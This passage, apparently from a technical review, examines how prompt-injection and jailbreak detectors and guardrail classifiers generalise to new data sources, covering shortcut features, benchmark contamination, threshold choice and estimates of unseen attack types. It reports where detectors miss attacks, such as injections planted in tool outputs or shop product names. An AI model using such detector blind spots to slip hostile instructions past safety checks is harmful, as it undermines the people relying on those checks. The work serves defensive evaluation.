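If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.06 without one of them, its retention is 0.03, and its value as a sign of malice came almost entirely from that one dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama 3.1 8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma 3 27B (44%).

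Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple check. One of them had only 3% retention when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. The measure is also strict because it takes the worst result over 18 retrained probes. A weight can also fall without changing what the probe detects, because removing a dataset may shift weight between two features that carry similar information.

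In a further test, Fomin removed information about the datasets from the activations. An activation on Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Fomin found the 16 directions in this space that best distinguished the datasets, deleted them and retrained the probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed it by an average of 0.02 points. This suggests that the directions that distinguished the datasets also carried information relevant to the probe's task.

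The overall result hides a 21.4-point rise in accuracy on LLMail and a 34.4-point fall on InjecAgent. The original probe had 9.2% of its weight in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help detect attacks, so removing it makes detection worse.

Despite this evidence, Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 shortcut features lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets by 0.1 points. If those features had caused the losses, deleting them should have improved performance on new sources. However, the autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many of the others could carry the same information about the datasets. The result rules out a few bad features as the explanation, but the probes may still rely on shortcuts spread across many features. Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts are stronger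 evidence that probes can rely on style, though their training data made this especially likely.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier work on new sources. The table shows how each changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets:

| Method | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second model cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
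| Delete the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But accuracy fell by an average of 14 points on the six datasets with official test sets, and no method recovered even one point overall. Fomin did only moderate tuning and says better settings may exist for the method with a second model.

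The reweighting methods can't supply examples that the dataset lacks. If every prompt with Mosscap's instructions is malicious, the developer has to add harmless prompts with the same instructions. WildGuardMix similarly includes harmless prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, so that a jailbreak's style alone doesn't reveal the label. Fomin did not test adding such examples.

### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

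The pooled AUC is the weakest part of the headline result, because it compares scores from different classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives a harmful item 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, and another gives a harmful item 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2. Each ranks its own items perfectly, but pooling the scores puts the harmful item at 0.5 below the harmless item at 0.6, which lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.75. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz) gives a real example from text classification in which the AUC was 92% when averaged and 80% when pooled.

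Leaving out a dataset with only one label also changes the balance of labels in the training data. Without Mosscap, the malicious share of Fomin's training data drops from 47% to 41%. A classifier trained on a smaller share of malicious items tends to give lower scores, and here it would give them to a test set that is entirely malicious. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this effect can push the AUC on random data well below 0.5, and corrects it by keeping the balance of labels the same in every training set. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight when training the probes, which should remove much of this bias but wouldn't make the scores of different probes comparable.

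For probes that used the autoencoder's features, the pooled AUC was 0.838, while the average AUC within the mixed datasets was 0.867. This three-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of pooling, because the settings and datasets differed slightly. Cross-validation gave AUCs above 0.99, so pooling probably explains only a small part of the gap between the cross-validation and pooled results.

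The accuracy figures depend on the threshold but not on pooling. Fomin set the threshold at 0.5, while the best value ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. On BIPIA, the best threshold would have raised F1 by 17 points. An operator with some labelled examples from deployment could recover this kind of loss without retraining. On Jayavibhav, which had the largest gap, a better threshold would have raised F1 by less than one point, so the probe had become worse at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones.

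The paired accuracies were also measured on different items. The familiar-source figures use each dataset's official test set, while the left-out figures use the main pool, which Fomin mostly capped at 10,000 items per dataset. Mosscap, for example, has 27,728 items in its test set and 10,114 in the main pool. If one set is easier than the other, part of the gap would have nothing to do with training. This is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, but it could easily explain the 2.5-point gap on Deepset, where the test set has only 116 prompts and the margin of error is about 7 points.

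Fomin reports a gap between cross-validation and leaving a dataset out even on datasets with both labels, so single-label datasets don't seem to explain the whole problem. The weighted average gap was 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Fomin also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but that can't be right for the main probe. Its accuracy on BIPIA when that dataset was left out was 63.1%, so the gap there can't exceed 36.9 points, and the gaps on the other five were smaller. The 12.5 figure may therefore come from a different version of the probe. It is still plausible, since the four mixed datasets with official test sets had an average gap of 11.8 points.

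### Do released classifiers have the same problem?

Fomin trained the probes from scratch, so the gap doesn't directly measure the weakness of any product. Fomin did compare the probes with two released classifiers from Meta, and with Llama 3.1 8B prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other system's false-positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks each caught:

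| System | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as a judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
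| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probes outperformed Llama Guard 3 and the judge on indirect injections, which are hidden in outside text, but Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many as the probe at the same false-positive rate. Fomin's conclusion that the probes lead on these attacks is therefore only partly right. Neither of Meta's classifiers could process InjecAgent, because their input formats have no place for tool descriptions.

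The comparison reflects differences in policy as well as ability. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to detect harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward an email may not contain any. The judge's result also depended on its prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the prompt that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs.

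Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, provides better evidence on released systems. Liu tested fifteen prompt injection detectors on three benchmarks and adjusted each detector's threshold on each benchmark to flag 1% of harmless items, so badly chosen thresholds can't explain the differences in results. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where the text comes from an agent's tools. The detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

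PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The test inserted different attack texts into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. The developers had also trained PIGuard on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted the attacks in product names in a simulated shop's database, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had been trained on and 55.8% of the other nine. Training on an attack's text gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

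Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the simulated shop. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, so a detector can work well on a new source if its training data had a similar form. But Horizon-Labs did not perform well on every format, catching only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA.

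The problem also occurs in classifiers that read text directly rather than a language model's activations. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when training excluded three types of attack. The prompts came from shared templates, which made the random test especially easy. LEG's results on unseen topics were more encouraging, so leaving topics or attack types out of training doesn't always cause a large drop in performance.

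*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on attack families left out of training, with no false positives. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a classifier could score well by recognising that pool and flagging everything else. A stricter test would also use harmless prompts from a source left out of training.

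### When the test is too harsh or too kind

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether leave-one-dataset-out scores predict performance on a new source, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. The researchers reserved one source to represent a new hospital, estimated performance using only the other four, and then checked the estimate against the reserved source. They repeated this for each source and four types of model.

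In a study of heart recordings, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC, averaged over diagnoses, by 4 to 11 points depending on the model. Leaving out one source at a time gave average errors between −3.0 and +0.4 points. Individual estimates could still be far off, and for one neural network the errors had a standard deviation of 14 points. Heart recordings are very different from prompts, but the study suggests that leaving out one source at a time gives estimates that are roughly right on average and unreliable with only a few sources.

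Testing on a left-out dataset can be too harsh because each classifier trains on one source fewer than the final version. The loss is greatest when the missing dataset is the only one of its kind. For an operator who plans to screen business emails and will include similar emails in training, the 17.4% false-positive rate on left-out Enron emails is too pessimistic. A familiar-source test would be more appropriate, provided that the emails in deployment are similar. Testing on a left-out dataset can also be too harsh if that dataset follows a different policy from the others, since the classifier is then marked wrong for applying the rules it learned in training.

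Testing on a held-out dataset can overstate performance when the datasets resemble one another more than they resemble deployment. Many safety datasets reuse items from older ones, and in Fomin's experiments AdvBench partly made up for the absence of HarmBench. Merging related datasets before the test would help, but the test would still cover only attacks that someone has already collected. The miss rate could be much higher when people reword their prompts until they get past the classifier.

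An average over all the datasets may overstate or understate performance in deployment if the mix of inputs is different. If half of an operator's harmful inputs resembled AdvBench and half resembled HarmBench, the left-out figures for Llama 3.1 8B would imply a recall of about 67%. If they resembled AdvBench and InjecAgent equally, recall would be about 95%. Scores on individual datasets are therefore more useful than the average to an operator who knows roughly what the traffic contains.

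The test takes K rounds of training, which is quick for probes but compute-intensive for a fine-tuned language model. Some companies already use it routinely. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a commercial detector that undergoes leave-one-dataset-out testing on 16 public benchmarks before each release, though its headline scores still come from random splits. When ilion-bench, a role-play benchmark, was left out of training, the detector scored far below its average on it. An operator of a role-playing chatbot would need to know that before relying on the headline score.

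## Why scores fall on newly written prompts

A leave-one-dataset-out test requires retraining the classifier, and outsiders usually don't have the training data for a released one. They can instead write new prompts and compare the classifier's scores on new and public prompts. If it scores lower on the new prompts, the developer may have trained on the public ones, but there are several other possible reasons.

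### Ten classifiers and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: JailbreakBench (a set of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts), two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of these present a request as part of academic research or corporate work instead of asking openly for something harmful.

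Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts, possibly because of contamination, and that people choosing a classifier should give this gap more weight than overall accuracy.

### How much of the gap comes from the mix of prompts

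The two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Accuracy depends on this mix:

accuracy = h × recall + (1 − h) × specificity

Here h is the share of prompts that are harmful, which is 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. Specificity is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier passes.

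A classifier that passes almost every prompt will have much lower accuracy on a set with few harmless prompts. Across the whole study, LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. With those same rates on both sets, its accuracy would have been 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. That 24-point gap, which assumes no change in the classifier's ability, is close to the reported gap of 26 points.

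Rearranging the formula gives the recall on each set:

recall = (accuracy − (1 − h) × specificity) / h

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, this is (0.511 − 0.385 × 0.973) / 0.615 = 22% on the public prompts and (0.248 − 0.069 × 0.973) / 0.931 = 19% on the new ones. The table gives the same recalculation for the nine classifiers whose results Young breaks down by set:

| Classifier | Reported accuracy gap, in points | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
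|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

Five of the nine classifiers caught a much smaller share of the newly written harmful prompts than of the existing ones. For LlamaGuard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-9B, the difference of about 9 points is close to the margin of error. The gap for Qwen3Guard is real, and slightly larger in recall than in accuracy. The gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, and the remaining 3 points are well within the margin of error.

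These figures are based on the assumption that each classifier passes the same share of harmless prompts in both sets. That assumption can't affect the results much, because the new set has only ten harmless prompts. Even if Qwen3Guard had flagged all ten, its recall on the new prompts would be 36%.

The number of harmless prompts is also slightly uncertain. The rows of the paper's dataset table sum to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. The recalculation uses the stated totals, which are probably right because combining the two recalls for each classifier gives the paper's overall recall to within about half a point.

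A small gap is also a poor reason to choose a classifier, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and got 34% of the harmless ones wrong. In about 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts (44% against 49%) and got only 12% of the harmless ones wrong, so it would be the better choice for most operators despite its much larger gap.

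### What each explanation predicts

The mix of prompts is one of at least five possible explanations for a gap like this, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Contamination | The classifier does better on public prompts from its training data than on unseen prompts of the same style and difficulty |
| Overfitting to style | The classifier does well on new prompts written like the public ones, and badly on public requests reworded in an unfamiliar style |
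| Harder prompts | A classifier that trained on neither set, nor on anything like them, also does worse on the new prompts |
| Contestable labels | People who apply the classifier's own policy judge many of the "missed" prompts to be harmless |
| Different mix | The gap disappears when researchers score harmful and harmless prompts separately |

The remedy depends on the cause: a new test set for contamination, more varied training data for overfitting to style, and a clearer policy for contestable labels. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that other explanations are possible.

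Some of the labels are debatable. One of the new prompts asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The study counts a miss if a classifier allows either prompt, though few safety policies forbid such requests. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts (kappa of 0.89), but that shows only that they shared an idea of harm, which may differ from the classifier's policy.

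Labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of the drop in Qwen3Guard's recall on new prompts. It caught about 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts and missed 95. For its recall to match the 91% on public prompts, about 91 of those 95 misses would have to be harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful.

The way the study read the verdicts could also have contributed to the fall. Young does not mention "controversial", Qwen3Guard's third label, when describing the software that read the answers. If the software did not count that label as a flag, Qwen3Guard may have recognised more of the new prompts than its score suggests. The label is meant for cases such as a request with a plausible professional reason. Counting it as a flag can change the results a lot, as it did in the 14-model benchmark. When Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on Polish social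 media posts, counting "controversial" as a flag raised its F1 from 26 to 62 and its false-positive rate from 8% to 47%.

The new prompts also seem to be harder. Across all the models, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories, about 55% on the two public jailbreak collections, and between 77% and 97% on the five categories of new prompts that Young lists. But publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee that classifiers will learn to catch it. At least seven of the ten models failed on each of 291 prompts, and at least half of those must have been public, because only 145 prompts were new.

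Differences in style could explain much of the drop, even without contamination. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers generated many of the 1.19 million training samples by giving a language model dangerous keywords to include, such as the names of explosives. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". These pairs teach the classifier to rely on what the user wants to make rather than on the word "make". Many of the new prompts never name anything dangerous, so the pairs would help less with them.

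Contamination could explain the whole gap only if Qwen3Guard had trained on most of the harmful public prompts. Suppose it caught every one it had trained on and 30% of the rest, the same share it caught of the new prompts. To reach 91% overall, it would need to have trained on about 87% of the 800 harmful public prompts. That is possible if the developers added whole datasets to the training data.

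### A claim of memorisation

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, reports a larger drop. The researchers compared their detector with one from the security company Protect AI, which had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another. They describe this as evidence of memorisation.

The perfect score came from a private test of 50 items, a mix of harmless prompts, prompt injections and jailbreaks that a language model generated for the project. Protect AI is unlikely to have trained on those exact items. Neves and colleagues suggest instead that the language model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns, but a detector is supposed to recognise known patterns in new prompts.

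The zero came from the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which the paper calls JBB-Behaviors. Half of them are direct requests for harmful content, such as a phishing email, with no attempt to override another instruction. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the detector as a classifier of prompt injections and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A request for a phishing email is not a prompt injection, so the detector should not flag it. It flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones, as a working injection detector might. In a separate study, Fomin also found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests.

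Protect AI tested the detector on its own task with 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. According to the model card, recall was 99.7% and precision 91.6%, compared with 99.9% for both on the original evaluation set. The company chose the test, so it may be too easy, but a detector that had only memorised its training data would have done much worse.

The zero is also mislabelled in the paper's table as the highest F1 over all thresholds. Half of the prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667, and the zero must therefore come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 on JailbreakBench is less impressive against this 0.667 baseline, particularly as GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

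### Fitting a score to a test without training on it

Developers can also raise a score by choosing settings after seeing the test results. GuardNet's F1 on the private test was about 0.77 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 with a threshold of 0.65. The higher figure is the best result from the thresholds that Neves and colleagues tried on the test's 50 items. For this reason, they warn against choosing a threshold on the final test set.

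Qwen3Guard's headline score has a similar problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks. For each benchmark, it counts prompts rated "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, whichever gives the higher score. Counting them as unsafe gives 91.4 on Aegis and 68.9 on ToxicChat, while counting them as safe gives 76.0 and 82.8. An operator has to choose one option without knowing the correct labels, and either choice gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the report gives for PolyGuard.

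*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model towards a benchmark without its test items, for example by training on similar ones, and "benchleaking" for contamination, meaning training on the test items themselves. A high score that does not carry over to newly written variants is evidence of benchmaxxing, but the drop alone is not enough to tell the two apart, because evidence of benchleaking has to involve the test items.

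### Searching the training data

The most direct evidence of contamination would be finding the test prompts in a classifier's training data. Developers sometimes train on public test prompts. Protect AI lists one of the two jailbreak collections in Young's public set among the training datasets for its detector, and Neves and colleagues trained a version of GuardNet on the other. Neither detector was in Young's study, so these examples show only that such contamination could easily happen.

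Górski and colleagues found test items in the training data of their own classifier, Baszta, which detects five kinds of harmful Polish text. They compared each candidate test set with the training data, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, 899 were in the training data because the team had added the test set as an ordinary training source. Baszta's F1 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 99.7, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers excluded these results from their main comparison.

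On PolyGuard's Polish prompts, none of which matched the training data, Baszta had an F1 of 56 and a false-positive rate of 36%. Contamination probably accounts for much of the difference from its results on PL-Guard, but the PolyGuard prompts are also machine translations and their labels follow a different set of categories, which could contribute too.

Exact matching misses copies with small edits. Górski and colleagues removed 149 of the 1,000 items in a cyberbullying test because those items matched the training data. The other 851 come from a collection that also supplied training data, so some may be near-copies. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), about a language model for cybersecurity, describes a more thorough search. After looking for exact copies, the model's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens and marked a test item if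 more than half of its tokens matched a passage in the training data. They then compared embeddings to find paraphrases.

Finding test items that resemble the training data doesn't show that the resemblance affected the score. The *StepGuard* paper, which presents a classifier for agents, compares each test instruction with its nearest neighbour in the training data. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the instructions had a similarity below 0.90, where 1 means identical embeddings. The agents' tool descriptions were more similar, so the paper also evaluates a version of the model trained on filtered data. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it measures how the overlap affects performance. The filtered version's scores did not fall consistently.

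Outsiders can rarely run any of these checks. Górski and colleagues could confirm that their tests were new to Baszta, but had to assume the same for the Llama and Qwen classifiers. The Qwen developers describe how they generated and labelled their data, but not where the starting prompts came from.

### Testing the model without its training data

A language model sometimes reveals its training data by reproducing it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions, by giving each one a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Some models continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers, although none of that text was in the input.

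The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is strict, because ERNIE might have solved some leaked problems anyway.

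Most guardrail classifiers start from a general language model, which could already have been trained on the test prompts. The 20 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they provide no direct evidence about safety tests. The base model may also have been trained on a harmful prompt without its label, which would probably help a classifier less than a labelled copy. Researchers could run the same recitation test on Qwen3Guard's base model with JailbreakBench prompts. If the model recited the prompts, that would show it had been trained on them, but it might have been trained on them even if it didn't.

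Statistical detectors look for weaker signs, such as unusual confidence on questions from the training data. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them. The researchers trained models on half of the questions in six benchmarks and measured how well each detector could tell that half from the other. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.89. This fell to 0.80 after a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, even though the models kept most of the improvement in their scores.

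Detection was harder still when the contamination came at the end of training. The best detector's average AUC was 0.59, and most others performed close to chance. Training on the contaminated data raised one model's average score from 48 to 60. It also made the models more confident on the half of the questions they had not seen, so their confidence on the two halves was similar. These were reasoning models that write long answers, and a classifier that writes a one-word verdict may behave differently. But the result suggests that comparing a classifier's scores on seen and unseen parts of a benchmark could miss contamination that raises both scores.

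### Separating contamination from style and difficulty

Researchers sometimes rewrite a benchmark so that memorised answers no longer help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, point out that a lower score on the rewritten version is hard to interpret without the score of an uncontaminated model, because the rewritten questions might be harder.

They therefore tested 20 ways of rewriting questions on ten models, before and after deliberately contaminating them. They used two measures:

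fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result

On MMLU, a general knowledge test, replacing words with synonyms gave a fidelity of 0.94. With mild contamination, its resistance was 0.89, about the same as with no rewriting (0.88). Making the questions more analytical raised resistance to 0.97 but cut fidelity to 0.67. No method did well on both measures. Young's new prompts are probably similar to the analytical questions. Classifiers are unlikely to have memorised these new prompts, but the prompts test something different from the public ones.

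A developer could measure the effect of contamination by training two versions of a classifier. One would include the public test prompts, and the other would replace them with different prompts of the same style and difficulty. Then:

effect of contamination = (public recall − new recall) with the test prompts − (public recall − new recall) without them

Suppose a classifier trained on the test prompts has a recall of 91% on public prompts and 30% on new ones, a gap of 61 points. The same classifier trained without them has a recall of 75% and 30%, a gap of 45 points. Contamination would then account for 16 of the 61 points, and differences in style, difficulty and labels would account for the other 45.

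Outsiders without access to the training data could still test for contamination by writing new prompts in the style of each public collection, with the same mix of harmful and harmless items, and having people check the labels under the classifier's own policy. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new harmful prompts, contamination could explain little of its 61-point gap. Contamination would become the most likely explanation if Qwen3Guard caught far fewer and a classifier known to be uncontaminated did at least as well on the new prompts as on the public ones.

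## Estimating how much of the input space is missing

Newly written prompts can only test the kinds of request that someone thinks of. An operator also needs to know how often users will send requests of kinds that nobody has collected. The company in the earlier example could calculate bounds on deployed recall because it knew what share of harmful inputs was in untested languages. That share is often unknown, but a developer with the right kind of sample can estimate it using the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught.

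### The Good-Turing estimate

Take a random sample of n inputs and sort them into types, such as requests for malware in Spanish. Each type is a stratum. Let f₁ be the number of types that appear exactly once, known as singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) gives Alan Turing most of the credit for the idea.

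The estimate works because the next input from deployment is in almost the same position as an input removed from the sample. A removed input has a type that is missing from the rest exactly when it is a singleton. Comparing each of the n inputs with all the others therefore finds a new type f₁ times, so the next input should have a new type about f₁/n of the time.

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 harmful requests at random from a product's traffic, trains a classifier on them and sorts them into 1,200 types. If 400 of the types appear only once, the unseen mass (the share of harmful requests in the traffic whose type is missing from the sample) is about 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

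### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on how far the unseen mass can stray from its average value. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use these limits to bound the error of the Good-Turing estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ:

| unseen mass − f₁/n | ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

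The 1/n term allows for a small bias. The other term allows for chance variation in which types the sample contains and in how many of them appear only once. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the bound is 5.1 percentage points, so the unseen mass in the example is between 0 and 9.1%.

Suppose the classifier's recall is 95% on seen types and 50% on unseen ones. If the unseen mass is 4%, overall recall is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 93.2%. If it is 9.1%, the pessimistic case, overall recall is 90.9%, still only about four points below the recall on seen types.

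The bound is wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution of types. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 257,000 requests. But the usual error is much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, even for the least favourable distribution. For 10,000 requests, that is a typical error of at most 0.8 points. A large-sample approximation also uses f₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice:

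standard error ≈ √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n

If f₂ is 160 in the example, the standard error is 0.27 points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 4.5%.

Estimates from small samples are much less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimated unseen mass is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the assumed true value of 21%, but one different answer could have moved the estimate by up to 13 percentage points.

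These margins cover only random sampling error. The errors from sorting requests incorrectly, or from drawing the sample from somewhere other than deployment, can be much larger.

### Recall on unseen types

The 50% recall on unseen types was an assumption. A classifier may still catch an unseen type, and LEG did badly on only one of the four topics left out of its training data.

Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which new items do lead directly to errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in a language model's training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions after its initial training. The model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Harmful requests have more in common, so the unseen mass is a poor estimate of a classifier's miss rate.

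The developer can measure recall on unseen types instead of assuming it, by retraining the classifier without the 400 singletons and then scoring it on them. Each singleton then belongs to a type with no training examples, as a request of a new type would. If the retrained classifier catches 260 of the 400, recall on unseen types is about 65%, give or take 5 points, and overall recall is 93.8%. The 65% may be slightly too low, because with all the singletons removed at once, the classifier can't learn from some of them to recognize others.

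A developer with a second random sample, correctly labelled and not used for training, can skip this calculation. That sample already contains new types in roughly the right proportion, so recall measured on it accounts for them.

### What counts as a type

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the requests. If the developer sorted the same 10,000 requests into only the 13 kinds of harm in WildGuardMix, there would probably be no singletons, and the estimated unseen mass would be zero. If every different wording counted as a type, nearly every request would be a singleton and the estimate would be close to 100%. Neither figure would be wrong, because the first estimates the chance that the next request involves a new kind of harm, and the second estimates the chance that its wording is new. Immunologists make a similar choice when they decide which cells belong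 to one clone, and *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* examines how that choice affects estimates of diversity.

A type of input is useful for a guardrail classifier if recall is roughly constant within it. Types should usually combine topic, language and format, because recall varies with all three. Exact wording is usually too narrow, because classifiers often recognise requests that were not in their training data. If leaving a type out of training doesn't lower recall on it, the developer can merge it with a similar type.

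The developer should fix the types before looking at the estimate, since merging categories can easily make the unseen mass look small. Reporting the estimate at two or three levels of detail would show readers how much it depends on this choice.

Sorting mistakes matter more than usual because the formula relies on the rarest types. A language model that labels a request "chemistry misuse" instead of "chemical weapons" may create a false singleton. If 100 of the 400 singletons were false, correcting them would lower the estimate from 4% to 3%. Biologists have the same problem with DNA sequencing errors. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, note that researchers often delete singletons for this reason, which can distort the estimates in the other direction. A developer who drops every category with fewer than two examples will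 always estimate the unseen mass as zero.

### Blind-spot mass

A classifier may need more than one example to learn a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every type with fewer than τ examples as a blind spot. If P(x) is the probability of type x in deployment and N(x) is the number of examples in the sample, the blind-spot mass is:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all types x with N(x) < τ

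With τ = 1, this is the unseen mass. A higher τ also includes types with a few examples.

Pal and colleagues also define a version that gives more weight to serious errors:

B*(τ) = Σ P(x) w(x), over all types x with N(x) < τ

Here w(x) is the seriousness of an error on type x. The paper's example uses data from wrist sensors, split into short time windows. With τ = 150, walking adds nothing because it has 307 windows. Climbing stairs makes up 8.0% of the windows and has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.048. Falling forwards makes up 7.3% but has a weight of 1, so it adds 0.073. The researchers chose the weights for illustration.

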